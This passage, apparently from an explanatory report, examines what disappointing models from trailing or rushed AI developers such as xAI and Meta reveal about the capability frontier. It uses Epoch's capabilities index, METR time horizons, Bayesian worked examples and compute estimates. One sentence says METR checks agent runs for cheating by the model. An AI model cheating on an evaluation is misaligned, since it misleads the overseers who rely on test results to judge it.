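# What results from trailing or rushed AI developers say about the capability frontier

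## What is the capability frontier, and which developers are behind it?

The capability frontier is the highest level of ability that any AI system has reached by a given date. AI forecasters estimate where the frontier is and how fast it has been moving, then project it forward. Only a handful of companies have ever set it. Many others also train large models, and a good share of the results that forecasters see come from companies that trail the leaders or rush their releases. Forecasters disagree about how much they can learn about the frontier from these results.

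In *Grok 4* (July 2025), Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced a model whose reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, had run on a cluster of 200,000 chips with more than ten times the computing power of earlier efforts. Grok 4 set records on several tests. But the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, scores it at 146.9 on an index that combines many tests, against 147.1 for o3, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks before. In *hide's Shortform*, the forum user hide took Grok 4 as a hint of diminishing returns to reinforcement learning and computing power. A reply objected that xAI may use its computing power less well than older companies do.

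### Training and compute

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, and training rewards successful answers or actions, which makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. RL is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. xAI reported gathering checkable problems from many more fields for Grok 4. RL also produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

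Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has generally meant more capable models, but developers differ in how much capability they get from a given amount. xAI said new infrastructure and algorithms increased its training efficiency sixfold. Outsiders cannot check such figures, which is a large part of why Grok 4's results are hard to interpret. If a company multiplies its reinforcement learning (RL) compute by ten and gets a modest improvement, it may have reached a limit of RL or used the compute inefficiently, and the test scores could be the same either way.

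### Measuring the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best models eventually score near the maximum on any single benchmark, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have taken several of the same ones, and their results show which are harder.

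The arithmetic comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but different slopes. A rise in ECI from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score on ARC-AGI from 48% to 72%, but on WeirdML only from 49% to 59%.

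Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all these numbers together, so each model gets a range of plausible values as well as a central score. The estimates use only benchmark results, not release date, developer or compute, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale has no natural zero, so by convention Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The 90% intervals for Grok 4 and o3 both run from about 145.3 to 148.5, so on this evidence the two models are level.

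An index of benchmarks has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks themselves. Some of the scores come from developers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and a developer can tune a model for tests without making it much more useful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw signs of this in Grok 4, which had record scores on a long list of benchmarks but a middling place on an early crowdsourced leaderboard (*xAI's Grok 4*, 2025). Google DeepMind, one of the developers on the index, also funded the paper behind it, and some of its researchers helped write the paper, although Epoch AI runs the index independently and publishes the code.

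METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible measure, the length of task a model can complete. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempted most of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts sets the length of each task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. Before the scored runs, staff use a small practice set to find the tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, a step known as elicitation. Afterwards they check the runs for cheating by the model.

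The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

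Horizons have grown exponentially. METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary from October 2026. But the measure has become less reliable as models outgrow the tasks, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present collection. METR found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. METR also doesn't commit to testing every leading model, and in October 2026 its list of models without a horizon still included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. The ECI is the more complete guide for ranking developers in late 2026.

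### From a trend to a forecast

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses the scores to make simple forecasts. Epoch AI usually fits a straight line to the models that had the highest score on the day of their release, then extends it. Thirteen reasoning models have met that criterion since September 2024, and the line through them rises by 14 points a year. It reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

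OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Grok 4 is not among them because o3 and a stronger version, o3-pro, were already ahead of it. Similarly, when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, leaving some out because they had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. A disappointing model from a trailing developer therefore doesn't move the fitted line, but it can change a forecaster's confidence that the line will continue.

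That confidence matters a great deal to the longer forecasts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses tenfold annual growth in time horizons to estimate a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Forecasts like this depend on how much more RL can improve models, and Grok 4 looked like an early test of that.

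Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 62%, but the outcome was 82%. Epoch AI partly attributes that miss to respondents who judged the test hard and did not extend its existing trend.

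Extrapolation works badly when training methods change. Before reasoning models, the ECI frontier rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend to late February 2025 gives a score of 135.5, but the trend line for reasoning models had reached 143.8 by then. Forecasters who watch only the fitted trend learn of such a break after it has happened, so they have good reason to look for earlier signs, including from developers who are not in the lead.

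### Public and internal frontier

Both measures mostly cover models that the public can use, and the best of these is the public frontier. The internal frontier also counts models that developers have built but not released, and it can be months ahead. OpenAI published results for o3 about four months before it released the model. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the field in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Anthropic's best model in the spring of 2026 was Claude Mythos, which only the company's own engineers could use, apart from some cybersecurity work. Epoch AI's data has no entry for Mythos and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the record holder that spring.

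Outsiders sometimes see results from models that leading developers have not released. METR added an early version of Mythos to its results in May 2026, on the same day that it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Mostly, though, outsiders can compare only released models. A model that matches the best public system may still be some way behind what a leader is running in private, and these comparisons do not show how far.

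### Trailing and rushed developers

A trailing developer is one whose best model is clearly below the public frontier at the date in question. A rushed developer releases with less testing, tuning or checking than the leaders do. People often confuse the two because a company that is behind has a reason to hurry, but some developers are only one of the two.

Leading developers can also rush releases. Second Thoughts reported speculation that OpenAI had hurried GPT-5.5 out without much polish, which would leave room for a better successor soon after. If so, GPT-5.5 Pro set the ECI record despite the rush. The successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out eleven weeks later and scored 2.4 points above the standard GPT-5.5, roughly what the ordinary trend would give over that time. The scores offer little support for the speculation, though their uncertainty intervals are too wide to rule it out.

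A developer can also trail while doing careful work. The same review describes the Chinese company DeepSeek as doing "top-notch work" despite a shortage of American chips and capital, but attributes Meta's lag to internal dysfunction and turnover among leaders. A forecaster can learn from DeepSeek what a capable team can do with limited compute, whereas a poor model from a badly run project may reveal little beyond the state of that project.

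Scores make it fairly easy to tell whether a developer is trailing, but it is harder to tell whether one rushed, because most testing and tuning happens out of sight. Outsiders tend to infer haste from a disappointing result, so it is shaky to then use haste to explain that result.

### Who leads in late 2026

In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, two companies were ahead of the rest. The table shows the best score for each of nine developers.

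| Developer | Best model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
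| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order from third place to eighth means little. Google's entry comes from its lighter "Flash" line, and the data contains no larger Gemini model after February, so the table may understate what Google could do. The table probably overstates what the Chinese models can do. Second Thoughts argues that they do better on benchmarks than in real use, and estimates their true lag at about eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates that the best models whose trained parameters anyone can download, many of them Chinese, lag by three to four months on general benchmarks.

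Which developer is at the frontier depends somewhat on which abilities one counts, and the ECI and informed opinion have disagreed even about the leader. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially programming. But Google and OpenAI set every ECI record in those months, and Anthropic didn't set its first of the reasoning era until June, with Claude Fable 5.

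Any such ranking goes out of date within months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record for 23 days in late 2025. xAI's Grok 3 was more than five points below the best public model in April 2025, but three months later Grok 4 was within a point of the best. On this measure, xAI was barely behind when the argument over Grok 4 began. Moonshot gained six points between April and July 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, was reporting on a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, which came too late for the September data.

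Forecasters will therefore keep seeing disappointing models from companies that were not in the lead, and they can misread them in two ways. They can mistake a developer's errors for a limit of the technology, for example by concluding from Grok 4 that RL had stopped producing gains when xAI had merely used its compute badly. They can also blame every bad result on a developer's mistakes. A forecaster who does this but still counts good results as evidence of progress would go on predicting rapid progress long after it had slowed.

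## How far should one developer's result move a forecast?

A forecaster can avoid both misreadings by asking how much more probable the result was if progress has slowed than if it has not. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds that the forecaster gave beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% has odds of 3 to 7. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 was equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it leaves the belief unchanged, no matter how bad the result looked.

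### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a training method's returns have fallen, meaning that extra compute now adds much less capability than it used to. A developer then applies the method on a larger scale, and its model either meets expectations or falls short of them.

Suppose a reliable developer disappoints with probability 0.8 if returns have fallen and 0.2 if they have not. The likelihood ratio of a disappointment is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7. The forecaster's probability that returns have fallen rises from 30% to 63%.

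Now suppose that the developer botches half its runs, whether or not returns have fallen, and that a botched run always disappoints. The other half go as they would for a reliable developer. The chance of a disappointing result is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if returns have fallen and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they have not. The ratio is only 1.5, so the same disappointing result raises the probability that returns have fallen from 30% to just 39%.

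A success moves the forecast by the same amount whichever developer achieves it. If returns have fallen, the reliable developer succeeds with probability 0.2 and the error-prone one with probability 0.1. If returns haven't fallen, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Botched runs halve the error-prone developer's chance of success in both cases, so the ratio is one quarter for both developers. A success by either one therefore lowers the belief that returns have fallen to about 10%.

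The table repeats the calculation for other rates of botched runs.

| Runs botched | Chance of disappointing if returns have fallen | Chance if they have not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a disappointment | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 63% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 56% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
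| 75% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 31% | 10% |

Even a small rate of botched runs can greatly weaken the evidence from a disappointing result. If the method still works, a reliable developer seldom gets disappointing results, so a few botched runs make up a large share of them. A developer that botches nine runs in ten still provides a little evidence when it fails, and only one that botches every run provides none.

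A success is strong evidence only if the score is sound and the work is the developer's own. Suppose a fifth of the error-prone developer's failures would pass for successes because it had tuned its models for the tests or copied a stronger model. Its chance of an apparent success is then 0.28 if returns have fallen and 0.52 if they have not, so a good result lowers the belief that returns have fallen only to 19%. Its failures are still 1.5 times as likely if returns have fallen as if they have not. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to a developer's failures if they suspect bad engineering, and less weight to its successes if they suspect it of inflating its scores.

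### Repeated failures and known causes

Weak evidence can add up. If three error-prone developers fail independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the belief rises from 30% to about 59%. That is nearly as far as one failure by a reliable developer would move it.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because developers read the same papers, hire from one another and may all adopt the same flawed recipe. Suppose that half the time a shared flaw ruins all three runs, and otherwise the three developers perform independently and reliably. The chance of three failures is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.756 if returns have fallen and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.504 if they have not. The ratio is again 1.5, so in this case three failures move the forecast no further than one.

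Knowing why a run failed can be more useful than seeing another failure. If the forecaster learns that the error-prone developer botched its run, the belief should return to 30%, because the run would have disappointed whether or not the belief is true. If the run went as planned, the full ratio of 4 applies and the belief should rise to 63%. If the forecaster doesn't know which happened, the belief should be 39%. About 72% of this developer's failures are botched runs, so this one probably was too, but that doesn't justify ignoring the result.

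Forecasters often don't know how reliable a developer is. Suppose one thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable or to botch half its runs. A disappointment then has a ratio of 2.1, which raises the belief to 48%, and it also raises the probability that the company is error-prone from 50% to 64%. A forecaster who concluded from the failure that the company is error-prone, and then discounted the failure for that reason, would wrongly arrive at 39% by counting the same news twice. The forecaster needs other evidence for the error rate, such as the developer's earlier models or reports from people who worked on the project.

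### The price of a discount

Discounting a developer's failures commits the forecaster to something in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, set out the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before any evidence arrives, the average of the beliefs one might end up with, weighted by how probable each outcome is, must equal the belief one has now. If H is the claim and E the evidence, then

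P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The equation holds because whenever H is true, E is either true or false. In the example, the error-prone developer has a 69% chance of disappointing overall, and 0.69 × 39.1% + 0.31 × 9.7% = 30%. The reliable developer has a 38% chance, and 0.38 × 63.2% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 30%.

Yudkowsky concludes that weakening the evidence against a theory weakens the evidence for it to an equal degree. The example follows this rule even though a success lowers the belief to 10% for both developers, because the forecaster should expect the reliable developer to succeed 62% of the time and the error-prone developer only 31%. The average downward movement, counting each failure as zero, is therefore half as large for the error-prone developer, at 6.3 percentage points instead of 12.6. The average upward movement also halves.

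Anyone who discounts a company's failure because the company botches half its runs is implicitly predicting that it will disappoint about 69% of the time. If most of its later releases do well, the discount was too large and the earlier failure should have counted for more.

Some forecasters ignore an error-prone developer's failures but count its successes. They leave their belief that returns have fallen at 30% when the developer fails, and lower it to 10% when it succeeds. This is a mistake, because before seeing the result they should expect to end up at about 24% on average, and so they already expect to become more optimistic. The error grows with every release. Suppose returns really have fallen and ten error-prone developers try the method independently. On average, nine fail and one succeeds. A forecaster who counts all ten results ends up 80% confident that returns have fallen,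 while one who counts only the success ends up at 10%.

This mistake is hard to see in any single case. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described the logic of their trials. Courts treated both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Each trial used only one of these arguments, so only someone who had watched many trials could see the fault. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. Before a release, a forecaster can likewise record how far a good result and a bad one would each move the forecast.

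### How error-prone are developers?

The example's rate of one botched run in two is made up, and real rates are hard to find because developers rarely publish failed runs. Leading companies take the risk of a botched run seriously. *The Checklist*, a safety plan written from inside Anthropic, lists botching a major pretraining run among the ways the company could lose access to frontier technology.

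Statistics on released models offer a less direct measure. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from the amount of compute and how much from the skill of its developer. Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation:

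ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, and the left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds. The model's training compute is c, which the researchers calculate as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The term δ is the effect of the release period and captures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν is the effect of the developer, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

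The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Any other effect of size x is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/β). By this conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

The remainder, ε, is the term most relevant to botched runs. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The equation already accounts for developer and period, so this is a spread among models of the same company. The gap is about 1.27 log-odds, so if the less efficient model scored 50%, the other would score about 78% with the same compute.

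A model can therefore fall short by enough to hide the benefit of a large increase in compute. If the spread follows a bell curve and returns have not fallen, roughly one in eight tenfold increases in compute would produce a model no better than its predecessor. The figure is about one in five for a fivefold increase, which matches the reliable developer's 0.2 in the example, and more than one in three for a doubling. A disappointing result after a small increase in compute is weak evidence of falling returns, even when the developer is good.

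These figures are only a loose guide to the rate of mistakes. They cover 122 models from ten companies, and Mertens and colleagues note that specialisation and choices in fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) also contribute to the spread. A company may have built a model for a purpose that MMLU-Pro doesn't test, which makes the figures too high as a measure of error. But developers can also shelve their worst runs, which then don't appear in data on released models.

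The differences between companies are harder to use in a forecast. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times, which would make Microsoft 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. But these estimates include the effect of anything that raises a model's score for a given amount of compute, such as better data or a stronger model used as a teacher, and the researchers found the largest advantages among smaller models. Their coefficients for only the 61 larger models from major developers imply that Microsoft was just 1.3 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

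In the same group of larger models, Meta has the lowest estimate of any listed developer and xAI the highest. The result for Meta fits the reports of dysfunction there. The result for xAI goes against the suspicion that the company uses its compute badly, but it is weakly supported. The researchers waived their usual minimum of more than three models per developer when they put xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic on their list of main developers. In the full sample, the standard errors for all three are nearly as large as the estimates, so the study can't establish that they are more efficient than small developers or rank them against each other.

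### Does compute explain the frontier?

The study's best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues applied their equation to the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute.

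The score rose by 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while the effect of the individual model subtracted 1.3. Technique mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally to that drop. The researchers conclude that a developer without access to ever more compute is likely to fall behind at the frontier but can still become very good at making small models.

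If this were still true, a forecaster could judge most developers by their compute. A company with as much compute as the leaders should produce a model about as good as theirs. If several such companies fell short of the trend, the most likely explanation would be that extra compute was improving models less than before.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a very different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's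 Shortform*.

Kaplan's evidence includes pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

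Both sides therefore use GPT-4.5 as their main evidence. Mertens and colleagues rank it as the top model and attribute its score to its enormous compute. Kaplan describes it as a model with superb pretraining that lost to o3, which had worse pretraining and much more reinforcement learning. Both descriptions can be correct, because the MIT study leaves out reasoning models. The researchers had no data on the compute that such models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded reasoning models, including o1, as a check, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

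The study's data also end in March 2025, before Llama 4 or Grok 4 came out. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of the long programming tasks on which developers now compete. For a forecast made in late 2026, Kaplan's account is the better guide to how leading developers make progress. But 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, points out that Anthropic didn't disclose which algorithms it had used or how much each contributed.

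Part of the disagreement may come from bad estimates of compute. Mertens and colleagues had no official figures for large proprietary models, so they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about forty times the ceiling that Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models. If that estimate is too high, the equation attributes too much of GPT-4.5's score to compute and makes the model look inefficient. A tenfold overestimate would shift about 0.8 log-odds from the model effect to the compute term, more than half of the 1.3 that the model effect subtracts. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, DeepSeek V3 became the top model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds.

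### Judging a developer by its compute

Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute before. In March 2025, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) posted a correction that the company had sent to a writer. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Errors of this kind change how to interpret a follower's result. Suppose a trailing developer uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and only matches the leader. If the leader used the same amount, the follower did competent work, and the lack of further improvement hints at a limit of the method. If the leader really used 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower needed four times as much compute for the same result, and poor execution becomes the better explanation. The correction can also make a follower that matched the leader with 10²⁶ FLOP look less impressive, because it would have seemed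 four times as efficient as the leader when the two were equally efficient.

Forecasters don't know how large a correction to make, because Kaplan wrote of "most" models without listing them. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov did lower an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series from the output of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to that of 25,000. A roughly twofold error is small next to the 41-fold spread in efficiency among one company's models, so even a correct compute estimate was only a rough guide to what a model should achieve.

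Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One reason is that many improvements work better at larger scale, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Switching to it from the older LSTM design was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷.

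The equation in the MIT study assumes instead that a technique multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the benefit of extra compute had grown over time. Their estimates suggested that it had, but were not statistically significant. If the benefits of techniques often depend on scale, a trailing developer with little compute may try a new technique, see almost no benefit and abandon it, even though it would work well for a leader. That failure would reveal little about the frontier, even if the developer made no mistake.

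A small final training run also doesn't mean that a company needs little compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers use it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so ten times the research compute with the same staff makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A follower that matches the size of a leader's final run, but not the years of experiments before it, will probably get a worse model.

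Even capable developers can be slow to get results from a method that works. In a 2026 entry in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum user nostalgebraist split the ECI frontier into a separate trend for each company. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 appeared only in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it became about twice as steep. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more later, though others attribute the change to AI assistance with research. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster who judged reinforcement learning by Anthropic's results in early 2025 would have badly underrated it.

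## Did Llama 4's failure say anything about the limits of scaling?

Scaling means training larger models on more data, with more compute, and expecting them to be more capable. In the spring of 2025 Meta released disappointing models from its Llama 4 family and then delayed the largest one. Several news outlets took the delay as a sign that scaling was reaching its limits. Outsiders have since learned a good deal about how Meta trained these models, and the company has tried again with a new team, so we can now check that interpretation.

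### From release to shelving

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. In Maverick, 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) previewed a larger model, Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters and was still in training. Meta had used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick and reported that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

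Llama 4's development and release showed signs of trouble and haste. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Meta had delayed Llama 4 several times because it missed the company's benchmark targets. When users complained of uneven quality, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that the company had released the models as soon as they were ready and that outside services would need several days to set them up properly.

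Independent testers found Maverick decent but well short of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it an ECI of 132, which put it 15th of 101 tracked models at release. Meta's large model from July 2024 had scored 128. The trend line for reasoning models had already passed 143, but Maverick was not a reasoning model, and the older trend stood at about 136.

Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 on its index, one point below GPT-4o and four below DeepSeek's V3, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The models did worst on long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens, but on a 120,000-token story comprehension test, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

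Meta never released Behemoth, which was due in April and then in June. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that the release had slipped to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. According to a summary of that story, *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model*, leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning the model. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company had never released everything it developed (BusinessGhana, *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*).

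By January 2026, senior people at Meta were publicly conceding the failure. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything" (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*). Yann LeCun, the departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" its benchmark results a little.

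### The case for a wall

Axios called the Behemoth delay "another indicator" that the strategy of making everything bigger "could be hitting a wall" (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Delays 'Behemoth' AI Model Release*). SiliconANGLE (2025) took it as a sign that AI development might be slowing. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays 'Behemoth' AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* offered two possible explanations, a shortage of high-quality training data and diminishing returns from larger models.

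This reading had some support, because Meta was not the only developer to disappoint. PYMNTS pointed out that OpenAI had expected GPT-5 in mid-2024, fell behind, and released GPT-4.5 as an interim model. If the two disappointments were independent, together they would be stronger evidence than either alone.

GPT-4.5 also disappointed, but its pretraining had gone well. It still performed worse than o3, which had much more reinforcement learning (RL). This supports the narrow claim that extra pretraining had become a worse use of compute than RL. Behemoth could add evidence for this claim only if Meta had scaled it up far enough to test the claim and had trained it competently.

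### How much compute did Llama 4 use?

Anyone can estimate the training compute from figures that Meta published, using the same rule as the MIT study. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two make the prediction and four work out how to adjust the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count. Behemoth's compute is then

6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

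Outside estimates put the largest training runs of the time, such as those for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, at around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares the training compute of three Meta models with that figure.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
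| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 17% |

Estimates of rivals' compute are shaky, but the compute figure for Behemoth is consistent with Meta's other disclosures. Meta said it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the run would take about seven weeks. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take nine months. Meta had earlier promised a run on 100,000 chips, which could have completed the larger run in three months.

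The number of tokens is less certain. *Meta Superintelligence*, a post-mortem from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), suggests that Behemoth needed perhaps three or four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, whereas Meta said only that it had used more than 30 trillion. Even 60 trillion would bring total training compute to just 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the compute used in the largest runs.

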